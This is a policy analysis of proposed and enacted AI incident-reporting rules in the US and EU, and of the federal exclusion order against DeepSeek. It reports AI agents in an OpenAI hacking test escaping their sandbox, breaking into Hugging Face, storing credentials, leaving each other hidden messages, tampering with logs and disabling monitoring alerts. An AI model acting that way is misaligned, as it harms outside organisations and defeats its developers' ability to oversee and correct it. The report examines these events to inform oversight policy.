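S. 5601, from Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, would attach the duty to Pentagon contracts. The Vanguard USA reports that the bill covers companies that hold or are seeking such contracts. It applies to companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years and to contractors that use those companies' models.

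Contractors would have to disclose known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage and other material incidents affecting their models' security. They would also have to describe how they vet staff, control access and guard against insiders. The 72-hour deadline applies only to acute national security risks, so a less urgent incident could apparently wait for the next 90-day certification. The defence secretary would have seven days after an urgent notice to inform the armed services committees.

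The urgent notices grew out of an earlier bill that Gillibrand introduced on June 2, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). The bill would set deadlines of 72 hours for some incidents and seven days for others, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Contractors would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights or data, and what they had done to contain the incident.

A contract condition is easier to defend than a general duty because the Pentagon, as a customer, can ask its suppliers for information, much as it already does through its clause on cyber incidents. It also avoids the question of what the law should require of companies that have no dealings with the government. The armed services committees write an annual defence bill that nearly always passes, so a measure within their jurisdiction has a better chance of becoming law.

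But a developer can avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among them, and in October it was still in dispute with the department over limits on military use of Claude. S. 5601 could reach Anthropic's models through a contractor that builds on them, but that contractor might know little about what happens inside Anthropic. A general duty would apply whether or not a developer had a military contract, and the incidents of 2026 didn't depend on having one.

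### Voluntary alternatives

Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to set up channels for voluntary incident reports. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could use them. The institute would have to protect the confidentiality of anyone affected, link reports about the same incident, and sort security incidents from safety incidents. The bill also provides for a public database.

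Its definition of a safety incident is broad, covering any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. No harm has to occur, so near misses count. The broad definition places little burden on developers because reporting would be voluntary, and outside researchers could report incidents that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. But incidents known only to the developer would be reported only if the developer chose to do so.

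The rest of Warner's bill is mandatory. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access before facing a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could still test a finished model without hearing about an escape during its training. The bill defines a frontier model by its dangerous capabilities, which a new board would work out how to measure, and sets no computing threshold.

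The White House has its own voluntary accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

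None of these commitments requires companies to report incidents to the government. The January standards could lead to such a requirement, or at least require companies to detect incidents and tell their own management, which would help with the slow detection seen in 2026. But a company could have a safety team, an auditor and good internal controls and still decide for itself what to tell officials. The Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting is a duty, but it did so separately from the accord.

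### The dispute over state law

The most contentious part of the FRONTIER Act is pre-emption, which would override state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

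Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

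Supporters argued that developers need a single set of rules. Indiana Republican Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" might cause the United States to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft.

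Opponents wanted states to keep the power to act when Congress doesn't. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, objected to restricting states while they were trying to protect workers. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to two decades in which states had regulated technology while Congress stalled. The leaders of House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

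The lawmakers who wrote the draft then split it up, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The act would pre-empt state rules on public disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, a shorter list than the draft's. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set terms for their own purchases of AI. But the draft's three-year limit is gone, so the pre-emption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

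The argument that state laws create a patchwork is fairly weak for incident reporting. The three state laws share a definition almost word for word, and a developer can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest deadline. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at a December panel that conflicting state rules are hardest on smaller businesses. But his examples came from online age verification, and few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations.

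It is also not clear that pre-emption would weaken protection. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of thefts and losses of control that no state law covers, and state attorneys general could receive those reports and sue if they are not filed. Someone who wanted more reporting should probably choose the introduced bill over the three state laws as they stand, if those were the only options.

The better objections come from the details of the text:

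- **Smaller developers.** The federal duty covers models above 10^26 operations, but the pre-emption protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. States couldn't require incident reports from developers that the federal law leaves out.
- **Timing.** The pre-emption has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. For up to six months, developers might not have to file ordinary incident reports with either the states or Commerce.
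- **Later changes.** States couldn't widen their definitions after a new kind of incident, as California is considering. If a court struck down the federal duty, the bar on state duties might survive it.

(The bar applies to state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that this spares laws it has already passed, but that isn't how Trahan's office described the plan.)

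Utah Republican Doug Fiefia raised a version of the objection about later changes at the December panel. He plans to reintroduce a state bill that would require AI companies to report incidents, and he accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he thought even a three-year freeze was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way.

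Trahan has since moved closer to Butler's position. Her revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Because states could still pass stricter laws, her approach would remove much of the objection to pre-emption, but the industry would lose much of what it hoped to get in return for accepting federal rules.

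Moran's bill has no pre-emption clause, so developers would have to report to Commerce as well as to the states. California, however, might accept the federal report instead of requiring a separate one.

### What could still pass in 2026

None of the stand-alone bills looks likely to pass before this Congress ends. The House referred Moran's bill to committee, and S. 5601 and S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and perhaps a December vote on a package combining it with other AI bills. Eleven of those bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

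The annual defence bill is the best remaining opportunity. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that by December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The leaders hadn't yet released the final text.

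Lawmakers also proposed several reporting measures for the defence bill during the year. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, included a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would operate within the Pentagon (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026), so it would mainly concern the military's own use of AI. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described defence bill language that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats.

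A House amendment from Ronny Jackson of Texas was much milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue nonbinding guidance for contractors on insider threats. Even if the strongest of these measures survived in the final bill, it would create a duty for military suppliers but not for other frontier developers.

Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the bills will have to start again in committee. Democrats will then run those committees, which should help Trahan more than Obernolte. Moran will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills.

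## What the rules would catch, and whether reporting helps

Incident reporting rules differ most in the events they cover. The table shows how five sets of rules would apply to five kinds of incident at a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. None of the incidents has killed or injured anyone. CIRCIA's draft rule and the two House bills are included as if they were already law.

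| Incident | CIRCIA (to CISA) | California, New York and Illinois (to state agencies) | EU AI Act and Code (to the AI Office) | FRONTIER Act (to Commerce and some state attorneys general) | Moran's bill (to Commerce) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights but hasn't used them | Yes, 72 hours | No | Yes, 5 days | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 7 days |
| A developer's model breaks into another company during a test | The victim reports, 72 hours; the developer probably doesn't | Probably not | Probably, 5 days, unless the exemption for research applies | Yes, 72 hours, if it counts as loss of control | Yes, 7 days, if Commerce has designated the model |
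| A customer uses a model to attack other organisations | The victims report, 72 hours; the developer doesn't | Not below catastrophic scale | Probably, 2 to 5 days, if the harm is serious | Not below catastrophic scale | Probably, 7 days, as a sign of dangerous capability |
| A competitor distils a model through false accounts | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| An intruder reaches a developer's data through a supplier | Yes, 72 hours | No | Only if the breach seriously affects the model, 5 days | Only if the intruder reaches the weights, 72 hours | Only if the intruder takes the weights or nearly does, 7 days |

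All the rules except the state laws cover the theft of model weights. CIRCIA covers it, even though it wasn't written with AI in mind, because a copied weights file is a serious loss of confidentiality in the developer's own systems.

None of the five clearly covers distillation, though S. 5601, the Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers, might, since it covers suspected theft and espionage. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because developers are the victims of distillation and want the government to act. That gives them a reason to speak up without a legal duty, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in February 2026.

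The gap is more serious when customers use a model to attack others. When a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets in 2025, Anthropic could see the whole campaign. Under CIRCIA, each covered American victim would report its own part of such a campaign, if it noticed it, and might not know that the attacker was using Claude. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require anything from Anthropic unless the damage was catastrophic.

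### The Hugging Face case, date by date

If CIRCIA's rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have had to report by July 16, assuming its staff reasonably believed by July 13 that an intruder had caused a substantial incident. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on July 16 anyway. CISA would have received a description of autonomous agents whose source was unknown.

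OpenAI's duties are harder to work out. CIRCIA probably wouldn't have required it to report the damage at Hugging Face, because those were someone else's systems. OpenAI might have had to report that agents had taken over its own internal server, although it could have argued that this resulted from a test it had authorised.

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in because the injury requirement was not met. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. It does not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their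 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as another reason that the law expressly excludes evaluations like OpenAI's.

The deception clause arguably did apply, because the agents left each other hidden messages and tried to tamper with logs, and nobody had designed the test to elicit this behavior. The state would still have had to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs.

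If a machine the agents took over at Hugging Face had been running a model for a hospital, and a patient had died when the machine went offline, the incident would have been a loss of control that caused a death. OpenAI would then have had to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI's conduct and the lessons for other developers would have been the same as in the actual incident.

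The other difficulty is when the clock starts. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with Hugging Face until July 20, but it had learned of related trouble well before that. The next table shows when a report would have been due, depending on which discovery started the clock. (The 72-hour column applies to the FRONTIER Act, New York and Illinois, the five-day column to the EU Code, the seven-day column to Moran's bill and the 15-day column to California. The dates for the three states are hypothetical, because of the injury requirement.)

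| What OpenAI had learned | 72 hours | 5 days | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents were reaching the internet without permission | May 29 | May 31 | June 2 | June 10 |
| July 5: agents had taken control of an internal server | July 8 | July 10 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20: agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | July 23 | July 25 | July 27 | August 4 |

If the reporting period started on July 20, every deadline fell after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21, so even the strictest rule would have produced no new information. If it started on July 5, a 72-hour report would have been due three days before the break-in began. The choice between 72 hours and seven days matters much less than whether a takeover of the developer's own server counts as an incident. It might count under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

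It also isn't obvious whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. On-call staff looked into an alert on June 27 and advised that the test didn't need to stop. American law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so a regulator could argue that the clock started that day, even though no executive had heard about the alert. A developer would reply that security teams see alerts all day and that this one looked important only in hindsight.

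If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company has some reason not to look very hard for incidents. The federal rule on health data breaches addresses this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A similar clause for AI developers would need a standard for diligence, such as the monitoring duty OpenAI has proposed for California. Without one, companies would have to guess what a court might later expect.

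### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint runs to 31 pages, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
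- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Eighty incidents, counted as one violation each, would come to $200,000 per defendant, but the total could be much larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement.

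The complaint goes beyond Hugging Face. Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents," a phrase most news reports repeated. The number comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Not all of these were cyberattacks, and some may have been no worse than an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have. The total is still larger than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and nearly twice the 44 incidents METR had documented across several developers.

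California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office had served a subpoena in September and says that OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). (International Business Times UK dates the subpoena to October.)

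OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

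Neither claim is for a breach of SB 53, and news accounts of the complaint don't mention a failure to report. This fits Snow's testimony, since California could hardly punish OpenAI for not reporting an incident that state officials considered exempt. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

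One item in the complaint seems closer to triggering SB 53's reporting duty than the Hugging Face attack. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. An agent that did this outside a test by deceiving its developer would come close to meeting the law's deception clause. OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but such reports are confidential.

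The suit makes SB 53 look like a weak source of information. Officials learned about the 80 incidents only because one of them became famous and the attorney general started asking questions. Officials can get far more from a subpoena than from a four-item form, but they have to know there is something to ask about.

### Near misses, or only harm

New York briefly had a law that covered near misses. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report certain events even if no one had been hurt. These included unauthorised access to model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. The March 2026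 amendments replaced this definition with California's less than four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which the original wording would very probably have covered.

People who prefer narrow laws object that what counts as a near miss is a matter of opinion. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. AI researchers disagree about which behaviour is dangerous, and when a model does something nobody requested, the cause may only be a misinterpreted instruction.

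But if officials learn only about events that have already killed or injured someone, they will learn about most risks too late. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that reporting helps the government respond when models with threatening capabilities "emerge". That finding is hard to reconcile with a reporting duty that mostly begins only after an injury.

A rule can answer the objection about vagueness fairly well by listing events that either happened or didn't, such as somebody copying the weights or an agent reaching the open internet from a sealed test. The FRONTIER Act's clause on weights works this way, while Moran's near-miss trigger requires a developer to judge how likely the harm was and whether only luck prevented it.

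### Speed, accuracy and what a report should contain

Early reports are often wrong. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model that had attacked it when it published its first notice, and OpenAI's first notice was misleading about the research model's status. A company's lawyers will worry that an honest mistake in a 72-hour report will look like deception a year later. Reporting may also distract the engineers who know most about the incident, because they are the ones trying to stop it.

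The usual answer is to have developers report a little information at first and more later, as the EU's Code does. This works if the first report is short and developers have to correct any mistakes in it. California and New York require very little at first, but they allow developers to amend their reports without requiring them to, so an early mistake could stay on file.

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase set out what a fuller report should contain in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, a January 2025 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They recommend five groups of information, which would have looked roughly like this for OpenAI on July 21:

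- **The type of incident:** agents had escaped a hacking test and broken into another company.
- **The nature and severity of the harm:** stolen credentials, with the full extent still unknown.
- **Technical data:** the models involved, their access to tools, and which safeguards OpenAI had switched off.
- **The organisations and people affected:** Hugging Face, and possibly its customers.
- **The context and circumstances:** what the test was for, and how the agents reached the internet.

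The technical data would add the most to existing rules. A developer could complete California's short form without naming the model or mentioning that the developer had turned the safeguards off, but other developers would need those details to tell whether their own tests had the same weakness. Standard categories would also let officials compare incidents at different companies, though they would have few to compare at first.

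Filling in all five groups within 72 hours would be difficult. A sensible compromise might require the type of incident, the model and the affected organisations at once, since an office needs these to warn people, and the rest later. In any case, developers should tell the affected organisations before they report to the government, since an early phone call would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a well-organised form sent to Washington.

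### Confidentiality and liability

The case for making incident reports public is that information helps only the people who receive it. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had published an account, and a confidential report to an agency that didn't share it would not have led to that discovery. Customers and investors can also put pressure on a careless company if they know about its record.

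A public report can help attackers, especially if it describes a flaw that other companies haven't fixed. It may also embarrass a company that looked hard for problems while a less careful competitor stays quiet. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, though Google, Meta and the Chinese developers might have had them too. Meta has since disclosed some.

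These concerns are mostly reasons to delay publication. The government could receive the full report at once and, after a few weeks, publish a version without the dangerous details. Under the state laws, the public gets only annual, anonymised summaries, which seems too little.

Voluntary publication has a different weakness, which is that the developer decides which questions to answer. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to events from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local.

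Liability is a harder problem. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so any developer considering publishing a similar account now knows a state may use it in court. A lawyer would probably advise the next company to say less. CIRCIA and Moran's bill would reduce the fear of such use for reports to the government by keeping the reports themselves out of court.

The protection wouldn't cover the underlying facts, so California could still have sent its subpoena, questioned employees and sued over the same events. That partly answers the reasonable objection that the protection rewards carelessness. But the state would have to do more work, especially for AI incidents, because nearly all the evidence may be on the developer's servers, unlike in ordinary breaches. The protection therefore makes sense only alongside strong powers to investigate, which Moran's bill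 includes and the FRONTIER Act mostly lacks.

### Too many reports

CISA estimated in its draft rule that companies would file more than 200,000 CIRCIA reports over about a decade, so critics of the volume have a point. CISA can easily miss an important report among thousands of routine ones, and each routine report takes time that a security team could spend on defence.

If five frontier developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, they would file 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small team of specialists could read in full. Many would probably describe the same few problems, and the team could agree with developers to receive minor reports in batches.

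The number of reportable incidents could grow quickly as developers run more agents, especially if the definition included every odd action by a model. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents. If a company automatically applied a broad trigger to that many transcripts, it could produce an enormous number of false alarms. This is a reason to define the trigger carefully and revise it often. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how to sort the information it receives, and its choice will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

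### Evidence from data breaches and the stock market

Data breach notification laws offer the best statistics on whether reporting helps, because American states adopted them at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after their laws, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1% on average.

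Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) examines which parts of the laws matter. It compares each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that hadn't yet done so, chosen to match that state's earlier record. Requiring companies only to tell consumers had a small effect. Requiring them to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches appeared to increase identity theft reports by about 4%.

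Both results bear on AI. The benefit of telling a regulator suggests that reporting to officials can achieve something that letters to customers can't, and the result for low-risk breaches supports the concern that there could be too many reports. However, these studies count people who complained to the government. A law that leads to more breach letters may prompt more people to check their accounts and complain, which would make the law look worse than it is.

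The SEC's rule on cyber incidents is newer, and there is less evidence about whether it has improved security. Before it, companies had much more discretion over what to disclose. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks companies disclosed with those they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was revealed, compared with 0.7% for disclosed attacks. This is consistent with companies hiding the more serious attacks, although investors may also have been punishing the concealment. If AI developers behave similarly, the incidents they have volunteered so far may be less serious than the ones they have withheld.

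The rule took effect in December 2023. In a review of its first year, the law firm Paul Hastings counted 60% more disclosures of cyber incidents, but fewer than 10% described a material effect on the business. Many companies had filed early to be safe. In May 2024, the SEC's director of corporation finance, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents they hadn't judged to be material, because investors couldn't tell which ones mattered. A ransomware gang also tried to use the rule against a victim, complaining to the SEC a month before it took effect that the software company MeridianLink hadn't disclosed the gang's attack.

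An AI developer under a strict deadline would probably file a short, cautious report that is hard to learn from, as these companies did. But an agency can ask follow-up questions in private, which investors generally can't do.

### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

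The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the collection of reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of an unsafe event, often one involving the reporter's own mistake.
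2. Expert analysts read it, and may call the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes anything that identifies the reporter and adds the report to a public database.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 each year.

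This is good evidence that people will report near misses when they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, and there is no similar country without such a system to compare with. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common a hazard is.

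The Three Mile Island accident shows how reporting can fail. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and the core partly melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator had both looked into Davis-Besse, but neither had told other operators what to do differently. Both House bills on AI would allow the same failure, because they don't require Commerce to warn anyone.

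### What carries over to a handful of companies

The confidentiality of aviation incident reporting would be hard to copy in AI because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers. If an agency reported that one company's agents had escaped a hacking test and attacked a site that hosts AI models, others in the industry would know which company it was. Anonymised annual summaries have the same problem, and officials may remove so much identifying detail that the summaries become useless.

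The aviation system might work better for employees. A few thousand people at the leading developers run tests and respond to alerts, and a neutral body could take reports from them and protect their identities. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices agents talking to each other might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the $10,000 penalty for retaliation is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

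Statistical methods won't transfer well either, because nobody will be able to estimate a reporting law's effect precisely from a few companies whose models change every few months. Officials will have to learn from individual cases, much as accident investigators do, so they will need people who can understand a technical report and question the engineers who wrote it.

The small number of frontier developers does have advantages. An official can call all of them in an afternoon, and each company can check its own records for the same problem, as Anthropic did within two days. Officials could also verify compliance by inspecting a few companies' logs. SB 53 has no systematic way to do this, and enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*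 (2025).

The office that receives a report also needs to be able to act on it. LawAI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. If OpenAI had reported its compromised server to that office by July 8, officials could have asked the company to stop the hacking tests it had resumed the day before, but they couldn't have ordered it to.

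## How the US government excludes a foreign AI supplier

Officials have more power over what the government buys and runs than over what happens inside private labs. They have used that power most directly in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which the Department of Homeland Security issued against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

The law grew out of a dispute over Russian software. In 2017 Homeland Security barred agencies from using the products of the antivirus company Kaspersky, and Congress then created a standing process for such cases, run by the FASC. The first order did not come until September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

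### From recommendation to publication

An order goes through these steps:

1. The FASC assesses the risk and recommends excluding the supplier, removing its products, or both. It doesn't publish the recommendation.
2. It notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond unless it gets an extension.
3. Three officials decide, each for their own systems: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or reject it.
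4. If an official issues an order, the supplier has 60 days from notice of it to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

All three officials issued orders against DeepSeek. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order on July 24, 2026. CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to June 26, but MeriTalk, ExecutiveGov and Legal 500 give the July date. The department filed the order for public inspection on October 19 and published it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). By then it had been in effect for 88 days.

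The published order includes the department's reasons but not the underlying evidence. The Pentagon and intelligence orders include no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring. Since the recommendation is also secret, outsiders can't tell how the FASC weighed the risks or whether it considered a milder restriction.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have challenged the order in court. Its 60 days to do so ended on September 22 if it received notice when Mullin signed the order, but they run until December 19 if it received notice only through publication. China's foreign ministry objected to the order, but DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment, according to the Turkish site Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026). DeepSeek might gain little from a lawsuit, since many agencies had already blocked its service.

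### What agencies have to do

The purchase ban covers DeepSeek and its affiliates. Agencies must also keep these companies' products off approved product lists and the online marketplaces that officials use for routine purchases. The ban doesn't apply to national security systems at civilian agencies, which the other two orders cover.

The order is stricter than a 2018 law on Chinese telecommunications and video surveillance equipment because it requires the removal of DeepSeek products already in use. The 2018 law generally stops agencies from buying the equipment but lets them keep using what they bought before the ban, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026). A removal duty is also more useful than a purchase ban for an open-weight model, because an agency's engineers can download DeepSeek's weights for free and there may be no purchase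 to block.

An agency that can't remove a product immediately can ask for an exemption, a waiver of particular steps, or more time. It must explain in writing why it needs the exception, for example because a critical function depends on the product, and how else it would reduce the risk. CISA then approves or denies the request.

Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to make these requests, so the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the order was published. (CyberScoop instead describes the deadline as a requirement to ask 60 days in advance.) The agencies presumably had the order in July, but a vendor whose product was about to be removed might not have known about it in time to urge its customer to apply.

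Until an agency has removed everything, Homeland Security encourages it to monitor network traffic, keep better logs and watch for data leaving its systems. CISA may help agencies that lack the technical staff. The order has no end date, but the secretary must review it by July 2027 and every year after that.

### An American product built on DeepSeek

The removal duty also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The purchase ban, as quoted by Legal 500, does not include that phrase.

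Suppose a software company in Ohio downloads DeepSeek's weights, fine-tunes them on old benefit claims, and sells the result to the Social Security Administration as a tool for summarising applications. The tool runs in an American data centre and sends nothing to China.

The agency would almost certainly have to remove the tool because a third-party company used a DeepSeek model to develop it. Hosting the tool in the United States probably wouldn't change this. The order doesn't mention self-hosting, but Tamindir reports that The Register and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read its general wording as covering DeepSeek models hosted in the US. Moussouris considers this excessive.

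The purchase ban applies less clearly to the Ohio company's tool, because the ban names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. Downloading free weights surely doesn't make the company an affiliate. Homeland Security could argue that the weights in the tool are still a DeepSeek product, and the company could reply that it has changed them enough to make a new one. The dispute would hardly matter, since an agency that bought the tool would have to remove it at once.

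Other products are harder to classify. The answers below are a reading of the order's wording, not official guidance:

| Product | Purchase ban | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Yes | Yes |
| Unmodified DeepSeek weights that an American cloud company hosts | Probably | Yes |
| American tool fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Arguable | Almost certainly |
| American model trained from scratch on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not | Probably |
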